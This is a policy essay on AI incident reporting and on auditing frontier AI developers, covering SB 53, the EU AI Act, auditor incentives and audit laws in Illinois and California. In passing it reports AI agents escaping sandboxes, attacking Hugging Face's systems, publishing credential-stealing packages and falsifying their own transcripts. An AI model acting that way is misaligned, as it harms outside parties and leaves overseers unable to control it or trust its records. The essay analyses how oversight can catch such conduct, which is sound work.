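A notice also has to reach someone who will act on it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) cites emails and texts showing delays in Canberra too. A reporting law can help by naming the office that receives reports, but California's law would have sent this report to Californian officials, who weren't responsible for the Medicare website.

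### Which rules would catch an escape

The main reporting laws have different deadlines, but what triggers a report matters more, because a deadline applies only to incidents the law covers.

| | What the developer must report | Deadline | A model escapes a test and harms nobody | A model breaks into another company's computers and injures nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 53** | Death or injury from loss of control or from access to stolen model weights, a catastrophe, or certain deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Only if the model's deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | Often not, unless the damage is enormous |
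| **New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027** | Similar to California | 72 hours | Probably the same | Probably the same |
| **European Union** | Serious harm and, as the European Commission reads the law, serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Unclear | Probably, if a model on the EU market is involved |

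The analysis of California and Europe comes largely from LawAI, a legal research group. In California, deception is the only reporting trigger that doesn't require harm. The developer must decide whether the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", which LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* says no developer can judge with confidence. Kodama and Chen add that deception doesn't count if it occurs in a test designed to provoke it. If a model faked its records to get out of a hacking test, that might qualify, but the developer would have several arguments for not reporting it.

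SB 53 also covers only incidents that involve a model above its computing threshold. It isn't publicly known whether the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was above that threshold. LawAI proposes requiring developers to report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models, including those still in training.

European law could cover more incidents, but only if read generously. The AI Act defines a "serious incident" by the harm done by an AI system, meaning a model set up for some use. Legislators later added duties for the underlying models without adapting the definition. The closest category for the Hugging Face attack is serious harm to property, which appears to mean physical property. The European Commission's guidelines fill this gap by including serious cybersecurity breaches, and the Code of Practice has similar wording. LawAI thinks this covers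 attacks by a model on others as well as attacks on the model, but neither document binds a court.

A regulator may also not learn about incidents involving unreleased models, because the AI Act mainly applies to models on the EU market. OpenAI did not intend to release the research model behind most of the attack, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released on 9 July during the incident, also took part. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement probably brought the whole incident under the Act. If an attack involved only internal models, the developer might argue that it did not have to report the attack.

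OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office. It did not report an incident in May 2026, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It hasn't said whether it told the AI Office about the Australian breach. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may partly explain this uneven reporting. When the wording of a reporting duty is unclear, the developer decides first whether the duty applies, and the regulator may never learn of that decision.

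LawAI proposes that California make specific events reportable whether or not they cause harm, including a model getting around its developer's controls and an autonomous cyberattack. A precise rule suits these events because officials can require a report when a model leaves its sandbox without knowing how to build a sandbox. LawAI would also let the state add categories without new legislation, and require reports of near misses that developers consider important to public safety. In Congress, the FRONTIER bill would set a 72-hour reporting deadline, and three of its four triggers require no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

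### What happens to a report

Officials may learn little even from a prompt report. Under SB 53, as LawAI points out, a developer only has to state when the incident happened, why it is reportable and whether the model was in internal use, and describe the incident in "short and plain" terms. The European code requires much more. A developer must provide updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then submit a final report within 60 days of its resolution covering the root cause, the chain of events and any corrective measures.

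California also collects summaries of the risks from internal use, usually every three months. But a company only has to summarise the assessments it chose to make, so it can limit what it reveals by investigating less. LawAI would replace the summaries with quarterly reports on every category of catastrophic risk, and require an update within 24 hours if a risk rose substantially.

The public sees very little of this. California's incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services publishes only an annual, anonymised summary, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. The law's text on Counsel Stack requires even that summary to leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. Secrecy may encourage developers to be candid, and it keeps attackers from learning about weaknesses before the developer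 fixes them. But it also means the state can't send a report to other developers exposed to the same flaw. LawAI recommends alerting those developers confidentially.

### When reporting pays

Suppose a developer discovers an incident that it must report, and it cares only about money. Reporting costs *R* = $2 million in staff time, repairs, bad publicity and any penalty for the incident itself. Concealing the incident costs nothing unless somebody discovers it, in which case it costs *F* = $10 million. If the chance of discovery is *d*, concealment has an expected cost of *d* × *F*, so the developer reports only if

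*d* × *F* > *R*, which means *d* > *R* / *F* = 20%.

These figures are invented, and many companies care about more than money. But the model shows that a government can encourage reporting by making it cheaper, making concealment more expensive, or making discovery more likely.

| Policy | Cost of reporting | Cost of discovered concealment | The developer reports if the chance of discovery exceeds |
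|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $2 million | $10 million | 20% |
| Heavier penalty | $2 million | $40 million | 5% |
| Leniency for those who report | $0.5 million | $10 million | 5% |

Heavier penalties and leniency have the same effect here. California would need a new law to impose heavier penalties, because SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is less than the cost of reporting in this example. The fine alone wouldn't make the developer report even if discovery were certain.

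Aviation already offers a "safe harbour" from sanctions to people who report incidents. The European code offers partial protection by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI suggests that the AI Office could also promise to treat developers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and to focus on monitoring rather than punishing them.

But leniency can leave developers with too little incentive to prevent incidents. Suppose better isolation would cost $12 million a year and prevent ten reportable incidents. A developer that pays $2 million for each reported incident would avoid $20 million in costs, so it would buy the isolation. If leniency cut the cost per incident to $0.5 million, the developer would avoid only $5 million and wouldn't buy it. Leniency should therefore be limited. A regulator could waive the fine for a first incident but still require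 repairs, leave victims free to sue, and withdraw leniency from a company that keeps reporting the same failure.

The model also assumes that the developer already knows about the incident. If the law punishes only those who conceal what they know, a company can avoid both reporting and penalties by monitoring badly. LawAI proposes closing this loophole by requiring developers to have reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. A regulator could then penalise a company for failing to notice an escape that ordinary monitoring would have caught.

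Neither leniency nor a larger penalty works if the chance of discovery is near zero, so someone outside the developer's chain of command has to be able to discover incidents. Victims sometimes can. Hugging Face's investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the attacking agents, according to IBTimes UK. But a victim that keeps poor records may never notice an intrusion, and if an escape harms nobody, there is no victim to report it.

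### Employees who speak up

Employees may know about incidents that leave no trace outside the company. SB 53 protects staff in California who assess or manage risk when they report concerns to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on what the company is doing about their concern. A separate state law protects any California-based employee who reports a suspected legal violation.

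An engineer outside the risk team could still be unprotected. If a model left its sandbox without causing harm and the law didn't require the company to report it, the company's silence would not be a violation she could expose. Her position would be stronger if the company had broken a specific promise in its safety framework, so a vague framework gives staff less to report.

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise not to retaliate against staff who take information about serious risks to the authorities. Since August 2026, employees with contracts under EU law have also had enforceable protection. Staff doing the same job in offices elsewhere may depend on the company's promise.

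Whistleblowers can considerably raise the chance of discovery. Suppose ten people know about a concealed incident and each has an independent 3% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%, which is enough to make the developer in the invented example report the incident first. If only five people know, the chance falls to about 14%, and the developer again does better by concealing the incident. A company might therefore try to limit knowledge of incidents to a small group, which would also prevent its other engineers from learning from those incidents.

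California alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety, NPR reports. A law against retaliation may help an employee who loses her job, but she would still have to fight a rich company, and only a few other companies could offer her work on frontier models.

### Inspections and government tests

Inspectors can look for things that nobody has reported. For example, California alleges that on 20 September an OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox during a training run and used an outside chatbot. The company allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened. A short description of the incident might mention only the quick detection, while an inspector with the log could see the delay and ask why nobody had stopped the run sooner.

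SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to order a technical investigation or a follow-up report. LawAI's proposal would let the office compel records and testimony, bring in outside experts to examine the systems, and publish its findings. It would also require developers to keep evidence of an incident for five years, as the European code already requires of signatories. In Europe, the AI Office can request information and access to models for testing, and the Commission warns in its guidelines that developers that haven't signed the code may face more of these requests.

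These powers are useful only if the records are accurate. According to LawAI, some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified their transcripts. An inspector would therefore want to compare a model's account of its actions with network records the model couldn't alter. The inspector also needs to know what to ask for. Northern Rock's supervisors could have demanded almost anything, but they rarely visited and did little financial analysis.

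Government testers can find out what a model is able to do without relying on the developer's claims. But a weak test may miss a dangerous ability, as Anderljung and colleagues warned. Testing also reveals little about the developer's safety management. A government laboratory that runs a borrowed model in its own sandbox learns nothing about the developer's sandbox, how its staff use the model, or who responds to alarms at night.

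If officials test models only before release, they won't see a model that the company never plans to release, such as the one mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. A law could require developers to register internal models once staff start to use them widely, and let officials repeat a few of the company's own tests on each. If their results differed greatly from the company's, officials would have a reason to demand the logs, even if nobody had reported an incident.

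## How payment and selection change what auditors report

An outside auditor can look at logs and sandboxes that a regulator rarely sees, but this helps the regulator only if the auditor reports what it finds, and an auditor that loses money by telling the truth may not do so. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in every audit market they knew of, the audited firm hired its own auditor.

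### When the audited firm chooses and pays

A firm that can choose its auditor will tend to avoid strict ones. An auditor therefore gains from a reputation for leniency, which may also win it work from other firms, even if nobody asks it to lie. Price competition makes this worse, because an auditor that already knows what it will conclude can skip the expensive tests and charge less than a rival that does them.

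The bias need not be deliberate. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. They also cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the first agency seemed to have more business at stake.

Suppose an auditor finds that a developer's sandbox doesn't meet the standard. These figures are invented:

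- The auditor expects to earn *F* = $10 million in future fees from the developer, and has a chance *l* = 50% of losing them if it reports the flaw. Honesty therefore costs it *l* × *F* = $5 million.
- A false report has a chance *d* = 10% of leading to a penalty *P* = $20 million, so falsehood costs *d* × *P* = $2 million.

An auditor that cares only about money will approve the sandbox and be $3 million better off. It will tell the truth only if *d* × *P* is greater than *l* × *F*. A government could achieve that by raising the penalty above $50 million, but a small audit firm may not have that much. Shavell identified this problem with suing firms for more than they own.

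The government could instead change how the auditor gets its work:

- **Random assignment.** The regulator draws the auditor by lot, so the developer can't drop it for an adverse report. Honesty then costs nothing, unless the auditor also hopes to sell the developer other services.
- **Pooled payment.** Developers pay into a common fund, which pays every auditor a fixed fee. A developer can no longer offer more money for a better report. But if it still chooses the auditor, it also chooses who gets the fund's money, so honesty still costs $5 million.
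- **Re-checks.** A second team repeats a random 20% of audits. If a re-check always exposes a false report, the chance of escaping both the re-check and ordinary discovery is 80% × 90% = 72%. The chance of a penalty rises to 28%, and falsehood costs $5.6 million.

| Arrangement | Cost of an honest report | Cost of a false report | Gain from honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses and pays | $5 million | $2 million | −$3 million |
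| Pooled payment only | $5 million | $2 million | −$3 million |
| Re-checks only | $5 million | $5.6 million | +$0.6 million |
| Random assignment and pooled payment | $0 | $2 million | +$2 million |
| All three | $0 | $5.6 million | +$5.6 million |

A positive figure in the last column is also the smallest bribe that would tempt the auditor to lie. With re-checks alone, a little over $0.6 million would be enough. Using all three makes bribery much more expensive, but a developer that expected to lose hundreds of millions of dollars in sales could still afford it.

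### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a similar set of changes in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there that are likely to pollute heavily have had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures emissions and sends a report to the state's pollution regulator.

The scheme already barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, required its teams to be recertified every two years, and let the regulator disqualify it for inaccurate reports. Even so, the plants, the auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. A plant could buy an audit for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. Some auditors apparently skipped some of the measurements.

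The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a new system, which ran during 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the old one. The new system worked as follows:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Plants under the old system reported paying 24,000 on average.
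3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. Auditors knew the odds but not which plants the colleges would visit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

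Towards the end, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system, without telling the auditors that they might. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with what the plants were emitting.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the re-checks found that only 41% did. Auditors reported that 73% of plants were just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but the re-checks found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

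The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%, but auditors still placed 39% of plants just below the particle limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement can't be due only to more honest firms joining the new system.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others, mostly because of cleaner waste water. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of this gap. If the highest readings are capped, it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

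The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. They were the most likely to be punished if auditors reported accurately. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% where it exceeded the limit by less than half. Accurate audits seem to have changed plants' behaviour only where the regulator was likely to punish the violations they revealed.

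### Which change made the difference

The experiment shows that the combined changes worked, but not how much each one contributed. Every plant in the new system had randomly assigned auditors, pooled payment and re-checks, and the sample was too small to test them separately.

The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it started a year later. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, while reports under the old system stayed roughly flat. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more accurate, but the researchers didn't assign it at random, so something else that changed at the start of the second year could have contributed.

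Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform probably depend on one another. An auditor who was paid more but not re-checked could keep the extra money or share it with the plant. Auditors who were re-checked but not randomly assigned would still want a reputation for leniency. A government that copied only the cheapest part might get little of the benefit.

The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They warn that the results might have weakened after two years, for example if the colleges had begun to collude with the auditors.

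Re-checks would be harder to arrange for AI developers than for factories, where two honest teams sampling the same chimney should get similar readings. Honest experts may disagree about whether a sandbox is secure enough, and if their pay depended on agreeing, each would have a reason to give the conventional answer and leave out an unusual worry. Re-checks would work better for narrower questions, such as whether a test environment has a route to the internet or whether staff answered an alarm within 30 minutes.

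Random assignment would also need adjusting, because an auditor may take months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where learning about a client is expensive. But longer assignments would carry the same risk of capture as permanent supervisory teams.

### Enron, Arthur Andersen and the oversight board

American law on company accounts relies on re-checks and lets companies choose and pay their auditors. The law took this form after the collapse of Enron, an energy company that hid debts and overstated its profits before going bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for other work.

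Those fees gave Andersen a reason to be lenient, but the firm lost far more than the fees. Its staff had destroyed Enron documents, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice and it stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the business had collapsed. Andersen would have been better off losing Enron as a client. Its partners may have thought discovery unlikely, or the ones who handled Enron may have had more to lose from an honest report than the firm did. Penalizing an audit firm may therefore not deter the people who write its reports.

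The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted the other services that auditors could sell to their clients and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers audit firms, sets standards, inspects audits and disciplines auditors. The SEC oversees the board. Three former SEC chairmen had supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. In terms of the invented example, the law did more to increase an auditor's losses from a false report than to reduce its losses from an honest one.

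Auditors may have less incentive to be lenient now that a committee of directors hires them, rather than the managers who prepare the accounts. The heads of these committees told PCAOB staff that they use the PCAOB's inspection reports to judge auditors, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*. An auditor with poor inspection results may therefore lose clients, which would partly offset the business it gains by being lenient.

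### Whether inspections improved audits

Before 2002, audit firms reviewed one another. In *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015) examined whether investors trusted company accounts more once PCAOB inspections replaced that system. They reasoned that share prices should react more strongly to a surprise in a company's profits if investors believe the figures. The PCAOB introduced inspections in stages, so they could compare companies whose auditors had been inspected with those whose auditors had not.

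Investors' reaction to a surprise of a given size grew by almost 20%. The increase was not concentrated among Andersen's former clients, so it probably wasn't just a recovery from the scandal. But the study measures what investors believed, and they could have been wrong. It also doesn't account for the costs of inspection. Two of its three researchers had held research or advisory posts at the PCAOB, which did not fund the work.

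Other studies look more directly at the audits:

- Some foreign governments don't let the PCAOB inspect their auditors, even those that audit companies listed in the United States. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* finds that auditors open to inspection do better work. But countries that block inspections may differ from the rest in other ways.
- DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, studied audits of the checks that companies use to prevent errors in their accounts. After inspectors found more deficiencies in these audits, auditors issued more adverse opinions. That could mean auditors had become more honest, more thorough or merely more cautious.
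- The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones every three years. *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* finds that small and midsize firms under annual inspection deliver better audits and charge more for them. The pattern held when the researchers looked at firms that had moved from three-yearly to annual inspection.

Together these studies make it likely that inspections help, though their evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat. None of them assigned inspections at random, and nobody can re-measure a company's true profit as easily as the colleges re-measured smoke. DeFond and Lennox also note auditors' complaint that many reported deficiencies are really differences in professional judgement. Inspectors of AI audits would probably hear this complaint more often, because AI safety has fewer settled standards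 than accounting.

*Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the PCAOB's own inspections found audit quality still improving in 2025. But *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025* (The Brattle Group, 2026) counts 39 actions by the PCAOB and the SEC against auditors, down from 58 the year before. Penalties fell by 66% to a total of $17.9 million, less than the single $20 million penalty in the invented example. If that penalty also fell by two-thirds, a false report would cost the auditor less than $2 million on average, even with re-checks, and lying would again be profitable wherever the developer still chose its auditor.

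The oversight board also depends on the industry for expertise. The SEC appointed a new chairman who had spent forty years at the accounting firm EY (SEC, 2026). That experience is useful, but it adds to the risk of capture. He supports reassessing the inspection programme, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026).

### Paying AI auditors to be vigilant

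A government that pays AI auditors itself still has to decide what to pay them for. In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) use game theory to argue that paying auditors for each unsafe company they catch would fail, even though the government would pay only when it got a result.

Their model has a government, a group of auditors and a group of AI companies racing to bring a new product to market. The government can't tell good auditors from bad ones. Events happen in this order:

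1. The government announces how it will pay auditors.
2. Each auditor decides whether to invest in good tests. After fees from clients, good tests leave the auditor with a loss of 1 unit, but they catch an unsafe company 60% of the time. An auditor with cheap tests breaks even and catches nobody.
3. The companies see how good their auditor is and decide whether to take precautions. A company that skips them moves faster and is more likely to win the race, but it risks a disaster that would destroy its gains.
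4. A company that is caught must slow down to half the speed of a careful one.

Bova and colleagues compare the bounty with a payment that every auditor receives but must return if the government finds that it missed an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2 units, as in their main results, auditors end up with these profits:

| What the companies do | Bounty, good tests | Bounty, cheap tests | Returnable payment, good tests | Returnable payment, cheap tests |
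|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take precautions | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never take precautions | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Take precautions only if the auditor has good tests | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row matters most because it is the only case in which good tests change what companies do. Under the bounty, an auditor that invests in good tests deters its clients from skipping precautions, so it catches nobody, earns no bounty and loses what it spent on the tests. Auditors learn to use cheap tests, and companies go back to skipping precautions. A larger bounty wouldn't help, because an auditor with good tests would still have nobody to catch.

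The returnable payment rewards the auditor for deterring unsafe behaviour. An auditor with good tests keeps the money because its clients act safely, while one with cheap tests has to give it back. The payment only has to exceed the 1 unit that good tests cost. As the top row shows, the payment doesn't work perfectly, because cheap tests earn more once companies take precautions whatever the auditor does. Some auditors then become complacent, and unsafe behaviour can return.

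Mixing the two schemes is risky. In the model, the system broke down when bounties made up 20% of the money, but not at 10%. A bounty also tempts auditors to exaggerate what they find. Gujarat's accuracy bonus avoided both problems because auditors could earn it by correctly reporting that a plant was clean.

### The risk of overregulation

Auditing can also slow companies down when the danger is small, which Bova and colleagues call overregulation. If skipping a precaution adds little risk and saves a lot of time, society may be better off letting companies skip it. A payment much larger than 1 unit leads auditors to invest in good tests even in these cases. A payment just above 1 unit avoids most of the unnecessary delay but leaves more companies unsafe where the risk is high.

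The model also compares private auditors with a government that inspects companies itself and catches the same share of unsafe ones (60%). Direct inspection deterred more of the dangerous behaviour, but it caused much more overregulation, because the government kept inspecting where the risk was low. Private auditors stopped investing in good tests where they couldn't change companies' behaviour, because they would have lost money.

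This result depends heavily on who suffers from a disaster. In the main version of the model, only the company that causes the disaster loses from it. When Bova and colleagues add large enough harm to outsiders, overregulation stops being an important concern. That version is closer to an AI model breaking into other companies' computers. The comparison also assumes that a government regulator can't relax its inspections when it learns that a risk is low, though a competent one could.

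Other assumptions fit frontier AI poorly. The main results assume 50 AI companies, and the returnable payment helps less when there are only ten. The model also leaves out collusion, which the researchers say may be more likely when there are few companies.

Thomas's objection to regulatory markets applies here too. The government can't ask for its money back unless it discovers the failures auditors miss, so it would have to check their work itself. To extend the model slightly, suppose the government pays each auditor *g* and discovers only a share *m* of missed failures. When companies behave only under good auditors, an auditor earns *g* − 1 from good tests and *g* × (1 − *m*) from cheap ones, so good tests pay better only if *g* × *m* > 1. With a payment of 1.2 units, the government would have to discover more than 83% of missed failures. If it discovered only a third, the payment would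 have to exceed 3 units, which would cost more and lead to more overregulation.

Fines for negligent auditors could make up some of the difference, and in the model a high enough fine eliminates cheap tests except where the risk is very low. But even good tests miss 40% of unsafe companies, so careful auditors might leave the market if they expected fines for honest mistakes. Since the government needs its own monitoring either way, Bova and colleagues treat private auditing as a complement to government regulation, not a replacement.

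## Who audits AI developers, and with what access

Outside auditors have begun to examine frontier AI developers, though in most cases the developer still chooses the auditor. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised some auditors extensive access to unreleased models and staff. But no arrangement agreed so far would automatically stop a developer from proceeding after a bad report.

| Arrangement | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | What the auditor may see | What follows a bad report |
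|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 1405 and SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer | Whatever the developer agrees to show | Nothing automatic, though the audit may matter in a lawsuit |
| Illinois's SB 315, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | Materials needed to check compliance | Publication with redactions, and possibly a fine |
| White House accord | Left open | Left open | Left open | No penalty |
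| Anthropic's pledge | Presumably Anthropic | Not reported | Much the same as Anthropic's own risk teams | Publication, with some redactions |
| OpenAI's four agreements | OpenAI | Not reported | Some unreleased models, code, training data, monitoring systems and staff | Public reports |
| California's November 2026 proposals | Perhaps the state | Developers | Enough of the model to test it | Unredacted findings go to the state |

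### How a developer could pass an audit with an unsafe model

A procedural audit checks whether a developer followed its own framework, while a risk assessment asks whether the model and its safeguards are safe enough. Suppose a developer's framework requires these steps before a large hacking test:

1. Staff run 100 trials in which the model tries to leave its sandbox.
2. If it never succeeds, the head of security may approve the larger test.
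3. Staff keep a record of the trials and the approval.

Suppose a developer's framework requires 100 sandbox trials without an escape, and a signature, before a larger test. A procedural auditor would check the records and the signature, then pass the developer. A risk assessor would ask how much 100 clean trials prove. A model that escapes once in every 1,000 runs on average has about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of passing. If the larger test then involves 10,000 runs, the developer should expect about ten escapes. The developer could therefore follow its framework perfectly and still have a sandbox that isn't safe enough.

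A developer can also fail the procedural audit without putting anyone in danger, for example by forgetting to get the signature for a harmless model.

Procedural audits are still useful because they can catch a company that promises to answer alarms within 30 minutes but takes two hours. They are also easier than audits of the risk itself, because an auditor can establish that a signature is missing but can only estimate how often a model would escape. Auditing the risk also requires someone to decide how many escapes would be acceptable, which legislators have mostly avoided doing.

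### Illinois requires an audit every year

Illinois was the first state to make frontier developers hire an outside auditor, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The duty applies from January 2028 to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out how the audit works:

1. The developer hires an auditor that has experience of working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other.
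2. The developer provides all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit. To protect its secrets, it may make the auditor read them on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying.
3. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure. It explains any material departures and assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority.
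4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

This is mainly a procedural audit. The Illinois rules on frameworks closely resemble those in California's SB 53, so each company sets its own thresholds and standards. The developer with the 100-trial rule could pass. An auditor who thought 100 trials were far too few could say so, but the law requires only recommendations on how to comply better. The auditor's right to see "materials" may not include testing the model.

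The developer is not allowed to make the auditor's fee depend on the result. That rules out the crudest form of pressure, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the following year, so an auditor who reports honestly could lose future work.

Officials may also learn less than the auditor did. A developer can redact a weakness in its sandbox on cybersecurity grounds, even from the copy of the report it must send to the state. It must describe and justify what it removed, so officials would at least know something was missing. The attorney general might then obtain the full report through an investigation.

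The attorney general can also seek a penalty if the audit reveals a violation. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.6% of a year's revenue.

A Massachusetts Senate bill would come closer to requiring a risk assessment. It would have outsiders evaluate the models themselves every four months, according to Axios reporting in Ya Libnan's *Newsom’s big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026). Anthropic backed the bill, while OpenAI backed a narrower version.

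### California regulates auditors but doesn't require audits

California has taken a different approach from Illinois. Two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 set rules for auditors, but developers don't have to hire one. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed both laws.

AB 1405 creates a public registry of auditors, and from January 2029 only those registered may sell or carry out audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. They may not take on a client if a financial, business or employment tie would likely impair their independence. According to Mondaq, they also may not evaluate their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the same matters at the client in the previous 12 months.

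The law is less strict about moves in the other direction, from auditor to developer. According to the bill's history in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an earlier version would have barred auditors from accepting a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to join the developer can therefore apply the day after finishing, and may be reluctant to upset a future employer. A longer ban, however, might discourage experts from becoming auditors at all.

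AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its client a report covering any deficiencies and how to fix them, whether the client followed its internal safety standards, and the limits of the audit. The state can investigate an auditor for misconduct, remove it from the registry and refer it to the attorney general. But if an auditor finds a dangerous sandbox, the law leaves it to the developer to act.

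SB 813 creates a voluntary status, "independent verification organisation", for auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI models. The state will grant the status and can suspend or end it. The text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) allows developers to pay these organisations market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Each organisation must report annually to the state on its methods, governance and funding, but the law doesn't require it to report its findings about any developer.

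Unlike the Illinois audit, this could support a real assessment of risk, but the law doesn't define what counts as a good result. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version would have created a commission with two sets of standards, one for compliance with the law and one to identify systems that went well beyond it and reflected emerging best practice. The final law drops the commission and has a state agency develop criteria for verifiers with the help of working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

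Developers' incentive to hire an auditor is possible help in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the developer's audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq suggests that courts may treat the audit as a mitigating factor, though the meaning is unclear. But a victim could also use any warning in the audit as evidence against the developer, so a developer that expects a bad report has a reason not to commission one.

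Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom brought the state's deadlines forward. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires the agency to publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027, eight months early, and to open the registry by 1 December 2027, 13 months early. The ban on unregistered auditors still starts in 2029. Illinois developers will need auditors a year earlier, so some may use the Californian registry to find them.

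The order also called for advice on stationing verification organisations permanently inside large developers. CalMatters reports that under the resulting recommendations, published in November, the state would license auditors and could revoke a licence for lack of independence or expertise. The experts also suggest that officials consider assigning auditors to developers.

In October, Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave the California Senate a reason for that change. He said auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so that the developers keep working with them. The state could reduce that pressure by assigning auditors to developers, as the researchers in Gujarat did with pollution auditors.

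Virginia's legislature has taken the smaller step of ordering a study of how to license AI auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models do what their developers intend). They also agreed to give the responsible staff enough authority and to accept outside assessment. An independent committee of each company's board would review internal reports on how well the controls worked.

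The accord has no enforcement mechanism, although President Trump called it "morally binding". A board committee could be useful because it can order changes that an outside auditor can only recommend. But directors generally also have to consider the company's commercial interests. A committee that learned of a weak sandbox just before a major release would face the same commercial pressure as the managers, and the accord gives nobody outside the company the power to overrule it.

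Anthropic had already promised more specific access. On 12 September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies to verify whether developers were slowing down. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable.

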